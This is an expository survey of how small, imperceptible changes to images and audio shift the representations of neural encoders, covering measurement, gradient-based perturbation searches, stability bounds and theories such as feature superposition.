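# How Imperceptible Input Changes Move the Representations Learned by Neural Encoders

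## Encoders, embeddings and what counts as an imperceptible change

A neural encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, into a code that other software can use. Image search compares photographs by these codes, music services use them to find similar songs, and some voice assistants pass them to a language model instead of the sound itself. Ideally the code would stay almost the same when the input changes in a way that nobody can see or hear, but it often shifts, and the shift can be large.

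The S3 tokenizer, a component of the speech synthesis system CosyVoice, converts a recording into 25 symbols per second, each from a fixed list of 4,096. In *StableToken*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to recorded sentences, with about 1/300 of the speech's power. Every word stayed intelligible, but the symbol strings for the noisy recordings differed from the clean ones by insertions, deletions and replacements amounting to 35.40% of the symbols. For ten seconds of speech, that is about 88 edits to a string of 250.

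Song and colleagues write that they set the noise so that it would not affect how people perceive the speech, but they report no listening test. Although the speech sounds the same, a listener with good headphones could probably hear a faint hiss in the pauses.

### Encoders, heads and task outputs

An encoder φ maps an input x to a representation φ(x). The representation can be a string of symbols, called tokens, or a single fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. An encoder that outputs tokens, such as the S3 tokenizer, is called a tokenizer. The rest of the system, the head h, turns the representation into the task output, such as a label, a transcript or a separated singing voice. The whole system therefore computes h(φ(x)).

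Kim, Urbano and colleagues (2019), in *Are Nearby Neighbors Relatives?*, trained a music system whose encoder turns about two seconds of sound into 256 numbers and whose head is a single layer that converts those numbers into scores for 50 tags. Their system for separating singing from its accompaniment is an exception, because its head receives the results of earlier layers as well as the embedding, and multiplies its answer by the original spectrogram (a picture of the sound's strength at each frequency and moment). In such a design, an input change can affect the task output without going through the embedding.

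Encoders are expensive to train, so one encoder often serves many heads, some built by people who had no part in training it. For this reason, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, argue for testing the encoder by itself. An unstable representation may not harm the one head someone tested but still cause another to fail.

### Three separate questions

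Replacing an input x with x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, may move the representation, change the task output, or be perceptible to a person. Almost any combination of these is possible.

Suppose an encoder φ produces two numbers, a and b, and the head h outputs "speech" if a is above zero and "music" otherwise. If b goes from 1 to 1,000, the representation moves a long way but the output stays the same. The output flips if a goes from 0.001 to −0.001, even though the representation barely moves. The only impossible combination is a changed output with an unchanged representation, because h would receive the same numbers. Whether a person can perceive δ depends on human sight and hearing, which are not part of φ or h, so a perceptible or an imperceptible change can occur with any of the other combinations.

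Real systems show the same variety:

- **Audible change, little movement.** An, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Character-Level Prosody Control for Mandarin Speech Synthesis*, found that the tokens of CosyVoice2, a later version of CosyVoice, hardly respond to changes in loudness.
- **Large movement, same output.** Random noise can alter a large share of a tokenizer's output while a speech recogniser further on still recovers the right words, as Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, point out.
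- **Small movement, worse output.** Slight changes to music lowered the scores of the tagging and instrument-recognition systems that Kim and colleagues tested, even though most embeddings stayed closest to their own originals.

Song and colleagues suggest why speech representations should often move a long way while the output stays the same. Developers usually train these tokenizers inside a speech recogniser, and the training penalty depends only on errors in the final transcript. Two quite different token strings that lead to the same correct sentence receive the same penalty, so training does not directly encourage stable tokens.

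Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistaken prediction but that looks to a human like a valid input. Because this definition considers only the effect on the prediction, it excludes an image whose representation has moved far away while its predicted label stayed correct. A test that counts wrong labels will also miss such an image.

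### How researchers state the size of a change

A digital colour image normally stores three whole numbers per pixel, each between 0 and 255. Papers usually limit a perturbation δ by capping the change to any one of these numbers, for example at 10 of the 255 levels, or about 4% of the range, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10/255. Some papers rescale the range to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the limit of 0.05 that Petrov and Kwiatkowska used equals nearly 13 levels.

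Such a limit caps how much each number can change, but not how many numbers change. An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and the perturbation may alter all of them. The limit also doesn't depend on where the change falls. A change of ten levels may go unnoticed as fine grain over foliage but be obvious as broad stripes across a clear sky.

For sound, the commonest measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the original with the power of the perturbation:

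SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of x / power of δ) decibels.

A higher number means a quieter perturbation. At 30 dB the logarithm is 3, so the original has 1,000 times the power of the perturbation. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude (the size of the swings in the waveform), so the perturbation's amplitude is 1/√1,000 of the original's, or about 3.2%.

| SNR | Power of the perturbation relative to the original | Amplitude relative to the original |
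|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 1/10 | 31.6% |
| 20 dB | 1/100 | 10% |
| 25 dB | 1/316 | 5.6% |
| 30 dB | 1/1,000 | 3.2% |
| 40 dB | 1/10,000 | 1% |
| 60 dB | 1/1,000,000 | 0.1% |

SNR is a poor guide to what people hear, and it can mislead in either direction. Because it is an average over the whole recording, it can hide a short, loud change. In a ten-second music clip at 30 dB, all of the perturbation's energy could sit in one ten-millisecond burst, a thousandth of the duration. The burst would then be as powerful as the music's average, and anyone would hear a click. SNR can also be low when nothing audible has changed. Delaying a steady 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond puts each peak where a trough was, so the difference between the two waveforms is twice as large as the tone itself. The SNR is −6 dB, which suggests severe distortion, but the tone sounds exactly the same.

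The masking threshold matches human hearing more closely. A loud sound hides quieter ones near it in time or frequency, and a psychoacoustic model estimates how strong an added sound can be, at each moment and in each frequency band, before a listener notices it. Zhang and colleagues used such a model to build noise meant to disrupt speech tokenizers. They summed the amount by which the noise exceeded the threshold in each band and penalized the total. But they weighed this penalty against how far the noise moved the representation, so the finished noise could exceed the threshold wherever that moved the representation enough. They also limited the change at any instant to 8/255 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. Twenty listeners still rated the audio quality only 3.01 out of 5 on average, and Zhang and colleagues say they were aiming for usable audio rather than true imperceptibility.

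The natural unit for a change of pitch or speed is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a listener can reliably detect. SNR and masking don't suit these changes, which alter the sound itself instead of adding to it. Musicians measure pitch in cents, with 100 cents to a semitone (the step between neighbouring piano keys). A rise of 25 cents takes a note from 440 Hz to about 446 Hz. The smallest changes Kim and colleagues used were 25 cents in pitch and 2% in tempo, together with noise at 30 dB and MP3 compression at 192 kilobits per second. They describe these as hardly perceptible to imperceptible, but they took the values from earlier work and did not test them on listeners. The pitch value is half the error allowed in a contest for pitch-tracking software, which doesn't establish whether listeners can hear the change.

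Whether people notice a change also depends on the circumstances of listening. Many people can distinguish two steady tones well under 25 cents apart when they hear one straight after the other, but far fewer would notice that a whole song was 25 cents sharp without the original for comparison. Playback volume, background noise and training also shift the thresholds, so a figure in decibels, cents or pixel levels can make imperceptibility plausible but cannot guarantee it. Only a test with people can confirm that a change is imperceptible for a given set of recordings or images.

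A change that a paper calls small may still be audible, so the paper's definition is worth checking. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) classes pitch shifts of one and two semitones as mild. These are four to eight times the smallest shift in the music tests, and most listeners would hear them in a direct comparison.

### How far a representation has moved

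The displacement is the distance between φ(x) and φ(x + δ). The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Doubling every number in an embedding gives a new embedding that is some Euclidean distance from the original but has a cosine similarity of 1 with it.

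Token strings need a different measure, unit edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the original string. Going from 12, 7, 7, 40 to 12, 9, 7, 40 takes one replacement in four tokens, a distance of 25%. Every replacement counts equally, even when the underlying change is slight. In one example from Song and colleagues, noise turned token 3485 into token 3517 in one branch of their tokenizer. These tokens differ in only one of 13 binary digits, but the replacement counts as much as any other. A high unit edit distance is therefore good evidence of instability, but weaker evidence that the representation has lost the meaning of the speech.

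The distance a representation moves is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that encoder. If someone multiplies every number coming out of an encoder by ten and adjusts the head to divide by ten, the system behaves exactly as before, but every Euclidean displacement is ten times larger. Cosine similarity is unaffected by this rescaling, but it also has to be judged against what is normal for the encoder. After the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the final layer of the speech encoder HuBERT had a cosine similarity of 0.079 with its clean version, while that of Whisper, another speech encoder, had 0.854. Whisper's word error rate on the same collection of recordings still rose from 2.1% to 111.4% (the rate can pass 100% because extra words count as errors), so a similarity of 0.854 evidently reflects a large change for Whisper.

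The natural way to judge how far an embedding has moved is to compare that distance with the usual distance between unrelated items under the same encoder. Petrov and Kwiatkowska do this with the universal quantile, the percentage of pairs of clean images whose embeddings are no further apart than those of the changed image and its original. A value of 50% means that the perturbation moved the image's embedding as far as the median distance between two clean images.

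Another measure is where the original ranks when all the clean items are sorted by their distance from the changed one. If the original is not the closest, a similarity search would return the wrong item. Kim and colleagues count every such case as an error. Petrov and Kwiatkowska report the share of changed images whose original is the closest, and the "breakaway risk", the chance that a changed image lies closer to another randomly picked image than to its own original.

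These measures can seem to contradict one another, so a study that reports only one can make an encoder look either robust or fragile. Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested the seven standard encoders in their main comparison with perturbations of up to 0.05. For every encoder, the median shift was larger than 99.9% of the distances between clean pairs, and at most 0.1% of the images kept their original as nearest neighbour. Yet the breakaway risk was below 0.5%. These results are consistent if the perturbation pushes an image into an empty region, far from its original and even further from nearly every other image. With 10,000 other images, a breakaway risk of 0.1% means that about ten are closer to the perturbed image than its original is, and one is enough to fail the nearest-neighbour test.

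Some papers compare whole collections of embeddings instead. *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (2026) uses the Fréchet distance to compare the distribution of embeddings for the original recordings with the distribution for the watermarked ones. The two distributions can match even if every recording's embedding has moved, so the paper also measures the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between the embeddings of each original and its watermarked version.

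### Random noise, ordinary changes and optimised perturbations

How δ is made matters as much as its size. An ordinary change is one made without reference to the model, such as MP3 compression, a watermark or a slight pitch shift. Random noise is the simplest kind, and experiments often use it as a control because its strength is easy to set. An optimised perturbation is computed from the model itself to have the largest effect or a chosen effect. It is called a label adversary if it is meant to cause a wrong class label, and a feature adversary if it is meant to change an internal representation.

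Zhang and colleagues found that Gaussian noise produced an error rate of 56.12% in the S3 tokenizer's output, while optimised noise of the same energy produced 99.88%. Geometry partly explains the difference. One second of speech at a common sampling rate consists of 16,000 numbers, so it can change in 16,000 independent directions. Random noise spreads its energy across all of them, and its component along any one direction is typically under 1% of its total length. An optimised perturbation can put all its energy into the few directions to which the encoder responds most strongly.

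Experiments with ordinary changes therefore show what will happen when people compress, stream and re-record media. Experiments with optimised perturbations show what an adversary could do and whether sensitive directions exist, but not how often people would encounter those directions by accident.

### Searching for the worst small change

The general problem behind optimised perturbations is short to write down:

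maximise d(φ(x + δ), φ(x)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here d measures displacement and ε is the permitted size of δ. The objective contains no label, so the search works on an encoder without a head. A targeted version minimises the distance between φ(x + δ) and the representation of another chosen input.

Nobody can solve this maximization exactly for a real network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with a small random perturbation, because at δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum, zero, and the slope gives no useful direction. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the distance would grow as each pixel or sound sample rose slightly, and changes every pixel or sample a little in the direction that increases the distance. If the total change to any pixel or sample exceeds the permitted size, PGD reduces it to the limit, which is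 the "projected" part. It repeats these updates, often dozens or hundreds of times.

Tokenizers need an adjustment because they choose each token by rounding to the nearest entry in a list. A small change to the input usually leaves the token the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues get around this by moving the continuous numbers that the tokenizer computes just before rounding. Once those numbers move far enough to cross a boundary, the token changes.

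Adding a penalty for any change in the task output would let a researcher search directly for perturbations that move a representation while keeping the output the same. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) uses this kind of penalty in one variant of its PGD attack, which targets the map of which parts of a sound contributed most to a prediction rather than a representation.

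PGD doesn't necessarily find the worst perturbation, so its result is only a lower limit on how far the representation can move. The result can also depend heavily on the number of steps. Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested several image encoders, including PixPro, with perturbations limited to 0.05. After five steps, PixPro's median displacement exceeded only 14.35% of the distances between clean images, by far the best result in the group. After ten steps the figure was 85.60%, and after fifty it was 99.9%, the same as for all the others.

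## Theory: how a small change can grow inside a network while the output stays the same

For a small enough perturbation, an encoder behaves almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix. That matrix determines which perturbations move the representation most. Whether this movement changes the task output depends on the head.

### The most damaging direction

To a first approximation,

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ,

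so the displacement is about ‖Jδ‖, the length of Jδ. Here J is the encoder's Jacobian at x, a table of rates of change. It has a row for each number in the embedding and a column for each pixel or sound sample. Each entry is the rate at which one embedding number changes as one pixel or sample rises. An encoder that turns one second of speech (16,000 samples) into 256 numbers has a Jacobian with 256 rows and 16,000 columns.

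Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular vectors, and stretches inputs along each one by a factor called its singular value. A perturbation of length ε along a direction with singular value σ moves the embedding by σε, so among perturbations of a given length, one along the top singular vector moves the embedding farthest.

Suppose the speech encoder's top singular value is 100 and the other 255 are 1. A perturbation of length 0.01 along the top direction moves the embedding by 1. Random noise of the same length typically moves it by only about 0.008.

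PGD moves δ toward the top singular vector of J without computing J. Close to x, the gradient of the squared displacement is proportional to JᵀJδ, so each step enlarges the part of δ along that vector by a larger factor than any other part. After δ is scaled back to the permitted length, that part makes up a larger share of it. If the limit applies to each pixel instead of the total length, the worst perturbation changes every pixel by the full limit, up or down, and the singular vector is only a guide to the signs.

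Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, used the Jacobian to measure how far the sparse codes of handwritten digits moved per unit of change in the image. A sparse code describes an image as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. Slight warps moved the codes most, steps towards a different image moved them less, and random noise moved them least. In the hidden layer of a network trained to name the digits, warps had less effect than steps towards another image, which is what a digit classifier needs.

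The explanation lies in filters that overlap. Take two filters d₁ and d₂ of length 1, both in use, and add ε(d₁ − d₂) to the image. One weight rises by ε and the other falls by ε, so the code moves by ε√2. But the two filters largely cancel in the image, which changes by only ε√(2 − 2d₁·d₂). The ratio is

1/√(1 − d₁·d₂).

The stretch grows from 1.4 at an overlap of 0.5 to 10 at an overlap of 0.99. The difference between two overlapping filters often looked like a small shift of a pen stroke, so the code was most sensitive to a kind of change that people ignore when reading digits.

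### Bounds built up layer by layer

The Jacobian describes an encoder near one input. The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once. It is the smallest L for which

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

holds for every x and every δ. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, bounded it one layer at a time. If one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants and sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU). Setting negatives to zero never increases a distance, so the layer's constant is at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix.

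For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they obtained bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product of all eight is about 793,000, or about 198,000 without the last layer, which computes the class scores. Neither product includes AlexNet's normalization layers, which need their own bound.

Such a large bound allows instability but doesn't prove it, because the direction one layer amplifies most may not be the one the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Szegedy and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, noting that a large bound doesn't guarantee that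 a small perturbation can do much harm, although a small bound guarantees that none can.

The calculated bound on how much a network can stretch an input change can be orders of magnitude larger than the stretch observed in practice. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares the two for a pair of pretrained networks, using the largest stretch found in a sample of inputs. For AlexNet, the bound was 2,510 and the largest observed stretch was 0.0073. For GoogLeNet, a deeper network, they were 9.67 × 10¹² and 0.048. Each network's true constant lies between its two values, and the observed stretch may be too low because sampling can easily miss a rare sensitive direction.

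*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) obtains tighter bounds by considering one input at a time. Near a given input, many ReLU units output zero and still do after any small change, so they cannot pass on a perturbation. The method gives better guarantees than earlier ones for AlexNet and VGG-16, both large image classifiers.

Researchers have mostly studied the directions that a network stretches most. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that few have asked whether the directions with the smallest singular values in the intermediate layers also make a network vulnerable.

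### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that small changes can have a large effect even without depth, because a single weighted sum is enough if it has many inputs. Suppose each of n inputs may change by at most ε. The sum rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. It then rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε.

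Suppose a sum has 10,000 inputs, with weights of size 0.01 and changes of size 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, each input contributes 0.0001 and the sum shifts by 1. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01. Aligning the signs therefore makes the shift √n times larger, where n is the number of inputs. This factor is 100 here, about 126 for one second of speech and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

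Small input changes can easily flip the output of a classifier that gives only the sign of such a sum. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the change to each input that exactly reverses the sum is twice the size of the sum divided by the total size of the weights. In the example above, the total size of the weights is 100, so changing each input by 0.01 turns a score of 0.5 into −0.5.

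Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits are consistent with this theory. An optimised perturbation that changed pixels by about 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused a classifier to misclassify every digit. Random noise about 16 times larger made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still classified about half of them correctly.

An embedding consists of many weighted sums, and one perturbation usually cannot align with all the weights at once, as Goodfellow and colleagues note for class scores. When the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, the best compromise is the top singular vector of the weight matrix.

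Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear has held up less well than the rest of their argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes the exact linear pieces of a network's output along the line between an image and its adversarial version. The two images lay on different pieces, and the output bent more often along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That seems right about exact linearity, but perturbations computed from a single gradient do fool networks, so a first-order approximation evidently still finds harmful directions, even if it misjudges how much the output changes along them.

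An encoder can have such directions and still preserve an image in detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, reconstructed recognisable photographs from the representations in several layers of image networks. They suggested that this does not contradict the reports of instability, because the damaging noise is very unlikely to occur in a natural image.

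### Why the task output can stay the same

Suppose the encoder is φ(x) = (100x₁, x₂) and the head uses only the second coordinate of the embedding. Changing x₁ by 0.01 then moves the embedding by 1 but does not change the output.

A linear head computes Wz from an embedding z, where W is its weight matrix. Adding a displacement v to z leaves the output unchanged if Wv = 0, and the set of all such displacements is the null space of W. If the embedding has d numbers and the head has k outputs, the null space has at least d − k dimensions. Kim and colleagues' music tagger computes 50 tag scores from a 256-number embedding, so the embedding can move in at least 206 independent directions without changing any score.

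Finding a large displacement that leaves the output unchanged therefore means maximising ‖Jδ‖ subject to WJδ = 0. With 50 scores, this condition removes at most 50 independent input directions, so the largest silent displacement is at least as large as the one along the 51st singular vector. If more than 50 of the encoder's singular values are large, some silent perturbation will move the embedding far.

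Song and colleagues attribute unstable tokens to training that penalises only the final errors. In the linear case, the error signal that the head passes back to the encoder is a combination of the rows of W, which are all perpendicular to the null space.

Some heads have more outputs than inputs. ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so the head's null space may contain only zero, and nearly every displacement changes some score. The predicted label can still stay the same because it depends only on which score is highest. If class a leads class b, a displacement v changes that lead by (w_a − w_b)·v, where w_a and w_b are the rows of W for the two classes. If the lead is 5 and w_a − w_b has length 2, a displacement must be longer than 2.5 to put b ahead. A much longer displacement also keeps a ahead if it is nearly perpendicular to w_a − w_b.

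### Rounding to tokens

Tokenizers add a step that can enlarge or erase a small displacement. Suppose a tokenizer computes 13 continuous numbers for each short stretch of sound, keeps only their signs, and uses those as the bits of a token between 0 and 8,191. Moving one of the 13 numbers from 0.01 to −0.01 flips a bit and changes the token, while the much larger move from 3 to 5 has no effect.

If each of a token's 13 bits flips independently with probability 0.02, the token stays the same only when no bit flips. This has probability 0.98¹³, or about 0.77, so about 23% of tokens change. Nearly nine in ten of the changed tokens differ from the original in just one bit.

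If the continuous numbers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the perturbation adds independent normal errors about 6% as large, about 2% of the signs change, which flips about 2% of the bits. A 6% error in the continuous representation thus becomes a 23% error in the token string.

Real bits are probably not independent. The share of tokens that change could range from 2%, if all 13 bits always flip together, to 26%, if no two ever flip in the same token. Flips are also more likely in some passages than in others, since silence and steady noise may leave many numbers near zero. Song and colleagues try to prevent flips with a quantiser that takes a majority vote on each bit.

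### An audio representation with a proof of stability

Researchers can build a representation that provably avoids this growth, at least for some changes. The best-known example for audio is the scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2012). It passes the sound through a bank of wavelets (short oscillating filters) that are fixed instead of learned, takes the strength of each filter's output and averages it over a time window. Averaging discards rapid variations in strength, so the transform applies another set of wavelets to recover them, then averages again.

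Two guarantees follow. Adding a perturbation δ never moves the scattering representation S by more than the size of the perturbation:

‖S(x + δ) − S(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

The other guarantee concerns time warps, which delay each moment t of the sound by a slightly different amount τ(t). For a smooth warp whose delays are short compared with the averaging window, the displacement is at most roughly

C · max|τ′(t)| · ‖x‖,

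where C is a constant and τ′ is the rate at which the delay changes. If the sound never speeds up or slows down by more than 2%, the displacement is at most about 0.02C‖x‖. Mallat's full bound has extra terms for the length of the delay relative to the window and for abrupt changes in the warp.

An ordinary spectrogram has no comparable guarantee. Speeding up a recording by 1% moves a component at 100 Hz by 1 Hz but one at 10,000 Hz by 100 Hz. A spectrogram with a 370-millisecond window separates frequencies about 3 Hz apart, so the high component moves to a different row. Wavelets tuned to high frequencies respond to a proportionally wider band, so the shifted component stays mostly within it.

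*A Deep Representation for Invariance And Music Classification* (Zhang, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2014) tested whether such stability helps classify 1,000 music clips into ten genres. A simple classifier mislabelled 35.5% of the clips when it used spectrograms and 21.5% to 24.0% when it used scattering, depending on the number of rounds. With the paper's own representation, which compares the sound with many warped copies of stored clips, the error was 22.0%, and it fell to 16.5% after tolerance to small shifts in time was added. Adding tolerance to pitch shifts raised the error to 18.0%, perhaps because pitch carries information about genre.

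A stability bound is not very informative without a measure of what the representation keeps, because an encoder that gave the same output for every sound would be perfectly stable but useless. The scattering bounds also limit the absolute size of a displacement, not its size relative to the distances between songs. If averaging brings the representations of different songs close together, a small displacement could still move one song's representation past another's. The proof depends on wavelets chosen in advance, so it does not apply to an encoder with learned filters.

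### Why trained encoders might be fragile

Neural networks can have adversarial examples without any training. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that in fully connected networks with random weights, a small change to the input along the gradient flips the sign of the output, with a probability that approaches one as the input dimension grows. High dimension and ordinary architecture are therefore sufficient, and an account based on what networks learn has to explain something more, such as which directions are sensitive or why one perturbation fools several separately trained networks.

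**Predictive but fragile features.** Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary picks the worst permitted perturbation for each input. A faint texture common in photographs of cats could be useful without being robust. Training for accuracy does not distinguish between useful features that are robust and those that are not.

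In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until its representation in a trained classifier nearly matched that of a target image. With a standard classifier, the finished images tended to look more like the starting images than the targets. They were effectively feature adversaries, although the researchers did not cap the size of the change. A new network trained on these images, with the targets' labels, still classified normal photographs well but had almost no robustness. When the researchers made the images with an adversarially trained classifier instead, ordinary training on them produced a network with considerable robustness.

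In another experiment, they added small perturbations to pictures so that a model would classify a dog as a cat, for example, and then labelled that picture "cat". The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. A network trained on it still classified normal, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

If this account also holds for encoders, separately trained encoders should share many sensitive directions, and a displacement should often point towards representations of other real inputs. The account is incomplete even for classifiers because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, others have constructed adversarial examples that use no predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

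Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that gradient descent, the standard training method, makes networks sensitive to small input changes. In their model, each input combines a few patterns from a very large set. They prove that a two-layer network learns the right patterns, but that each neuron also accumulates a small weight on nearly all the others. They call these small weights a dense mixture.

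Suppose there are 10,000 possible patterns, of which 100 are active at strength 0.1 with random signs, so that the input has length 1. A mixture with a weight of 0.01 on every pattern typically gives a response of about 0.01, because only 100 terms contribute and they partly cancel. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture shifts all 10,000 patterns in the direction of their weights, so their contributions add up to a response of 0.1, ten times as large. This is the same argument about aligned signs, applied to patterns instead of pixels.

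In this model, unlimited training data doesn't help, but adversarial training does, because it removes the mixtures and leaves most of each learned feature in place. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this prediction on AlexNet and ResNet-34 and found that, for most neurons, the weights before and after adversarial training remained closely aligned. *Feature Averaging* (2024) makes the related argument that gradient descent tends to merge many localised features into one that separates the classes well but is easy to disturb, even when a robust network exists.

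**Interference between features.** The most active recent line of work starts from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Normally few features are active at once, and the network can remove the interference by subtracting a small constant.

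An adversary can overwhelm that correction by changing many features slightly at once. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the network subtracts 0.2 before checking whether the feature is present. One other feature at its full strength of 1 contributes 0.1, which the subtraction removes. Raising all 100 by 0.03 adds 0.3, which is more than the subtraction can remove, so the network registers a feature that isn't there.

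Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Using the type of attack from *Toy Models of Superposition*, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between the number of features per dimension and vulnerability to the attack. Adversarial training reduced both. They suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples in general.

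Part of that correlation may be simple geometry. Gorton and Lewis estimate features per dimension by summing the encoder's squared weights and dividing by the number of dimensions, which gives the average squared singular value of its weight matrix. If 100 features of length 1 share 20 dimensions, that average is 5, so the top singular value must be at least √5, or about 2.2, compared with 1 for perpendicular features. We would therefore expect more vulnerability from the Jacobian alone.

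Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the more specific prediction that the overlaps between class directions determine the shape of the best attack. In small linear networks, PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated optimum. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 98% of the time when the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% when it did not. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

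The pattern was weaker in vision transformers, a common type of image network. Stevinson and colleagues measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On a ten-class dataset, the correlation was 0.89 when they limited the representation to two dimensions and 0.16 when they allowed ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li's model supports the claim that it is not necessary, since the model's patterns are all perpendicular and the network is still vulnerable.

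Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. This is evidence against superposition being the main cause, since adversarial training should then reduce it in every case. They estimated the number of features in trained image classifiers with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a representation into many rarely active components. Adversarial training cut the estimate by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but increased it by up to 100% on two-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. The estimates depend on how well the autoencoders work, so they are stronger evidence that the effect of adversarial training varies than evidence for a specific rule about when it reduces superposition.

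Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects interference with the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting, even where ordinary training kept all 100. The setup nearly guaranteed this result, because the weak features were only a thirtieth as strong as the others and a perturbation scaled to the whole input could easily mask them.

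In their survey of this literature, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary.

The three accounts are compatible, since a single encoder could have fragile features, dense mixtures and interference at once. But they come almost entirely from work on classifiers and small reconstruction networks. An encoder trained without labels has no class directions whose overlaps could be calculated, and for a tokenizer, the distance to the nearest rounding boundary may matter more than any of these three factors.

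The equations also don't give the probability that compression or a cheap microphone will shift a recording along a sensitive direction. That probability depends on how the errors from real equipment align with a particular encoder's singular vectors, and can only be found by measurement.

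## Image experiments with optimised perturbations

The first experiments of this kind aimed to change a classifier's answer. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label for each photograph and minimised

loss(h(φ(x + δ)), wrong label) + c‖δ‖².

The loss is small when the network outputs the wrong label. The researchers adjusted the weight c to find the smallest perturbation that still produced that label. AlexNet then labelled a series of different photographs "ostrich". The perturbations changed pixel values by an average of less than two of the 255 levels.

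These were label adversaries, but one experiment used an encoder trained without labels. Szegedy and colleagues added a car detector to a network that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, without changing the network itself. Small perturbations made the detector miss cars.

### Giving one photograph the representation of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, left the label out of the search. They took a source image x and an unrelated guide image g, and looked for a small perturbation that would give the source the guide's representation:

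minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ < 10/255.

φ is the part of the network up to a chosen layer. The researchers called the resulting images feature adversaries. They considered the distortion negligible at a limit of 10 levels. Larger limits made the noise visible, but it usually showed little or no trace of the guide image. They judged this by inspecting the images themselves and did not run a test with viewers.

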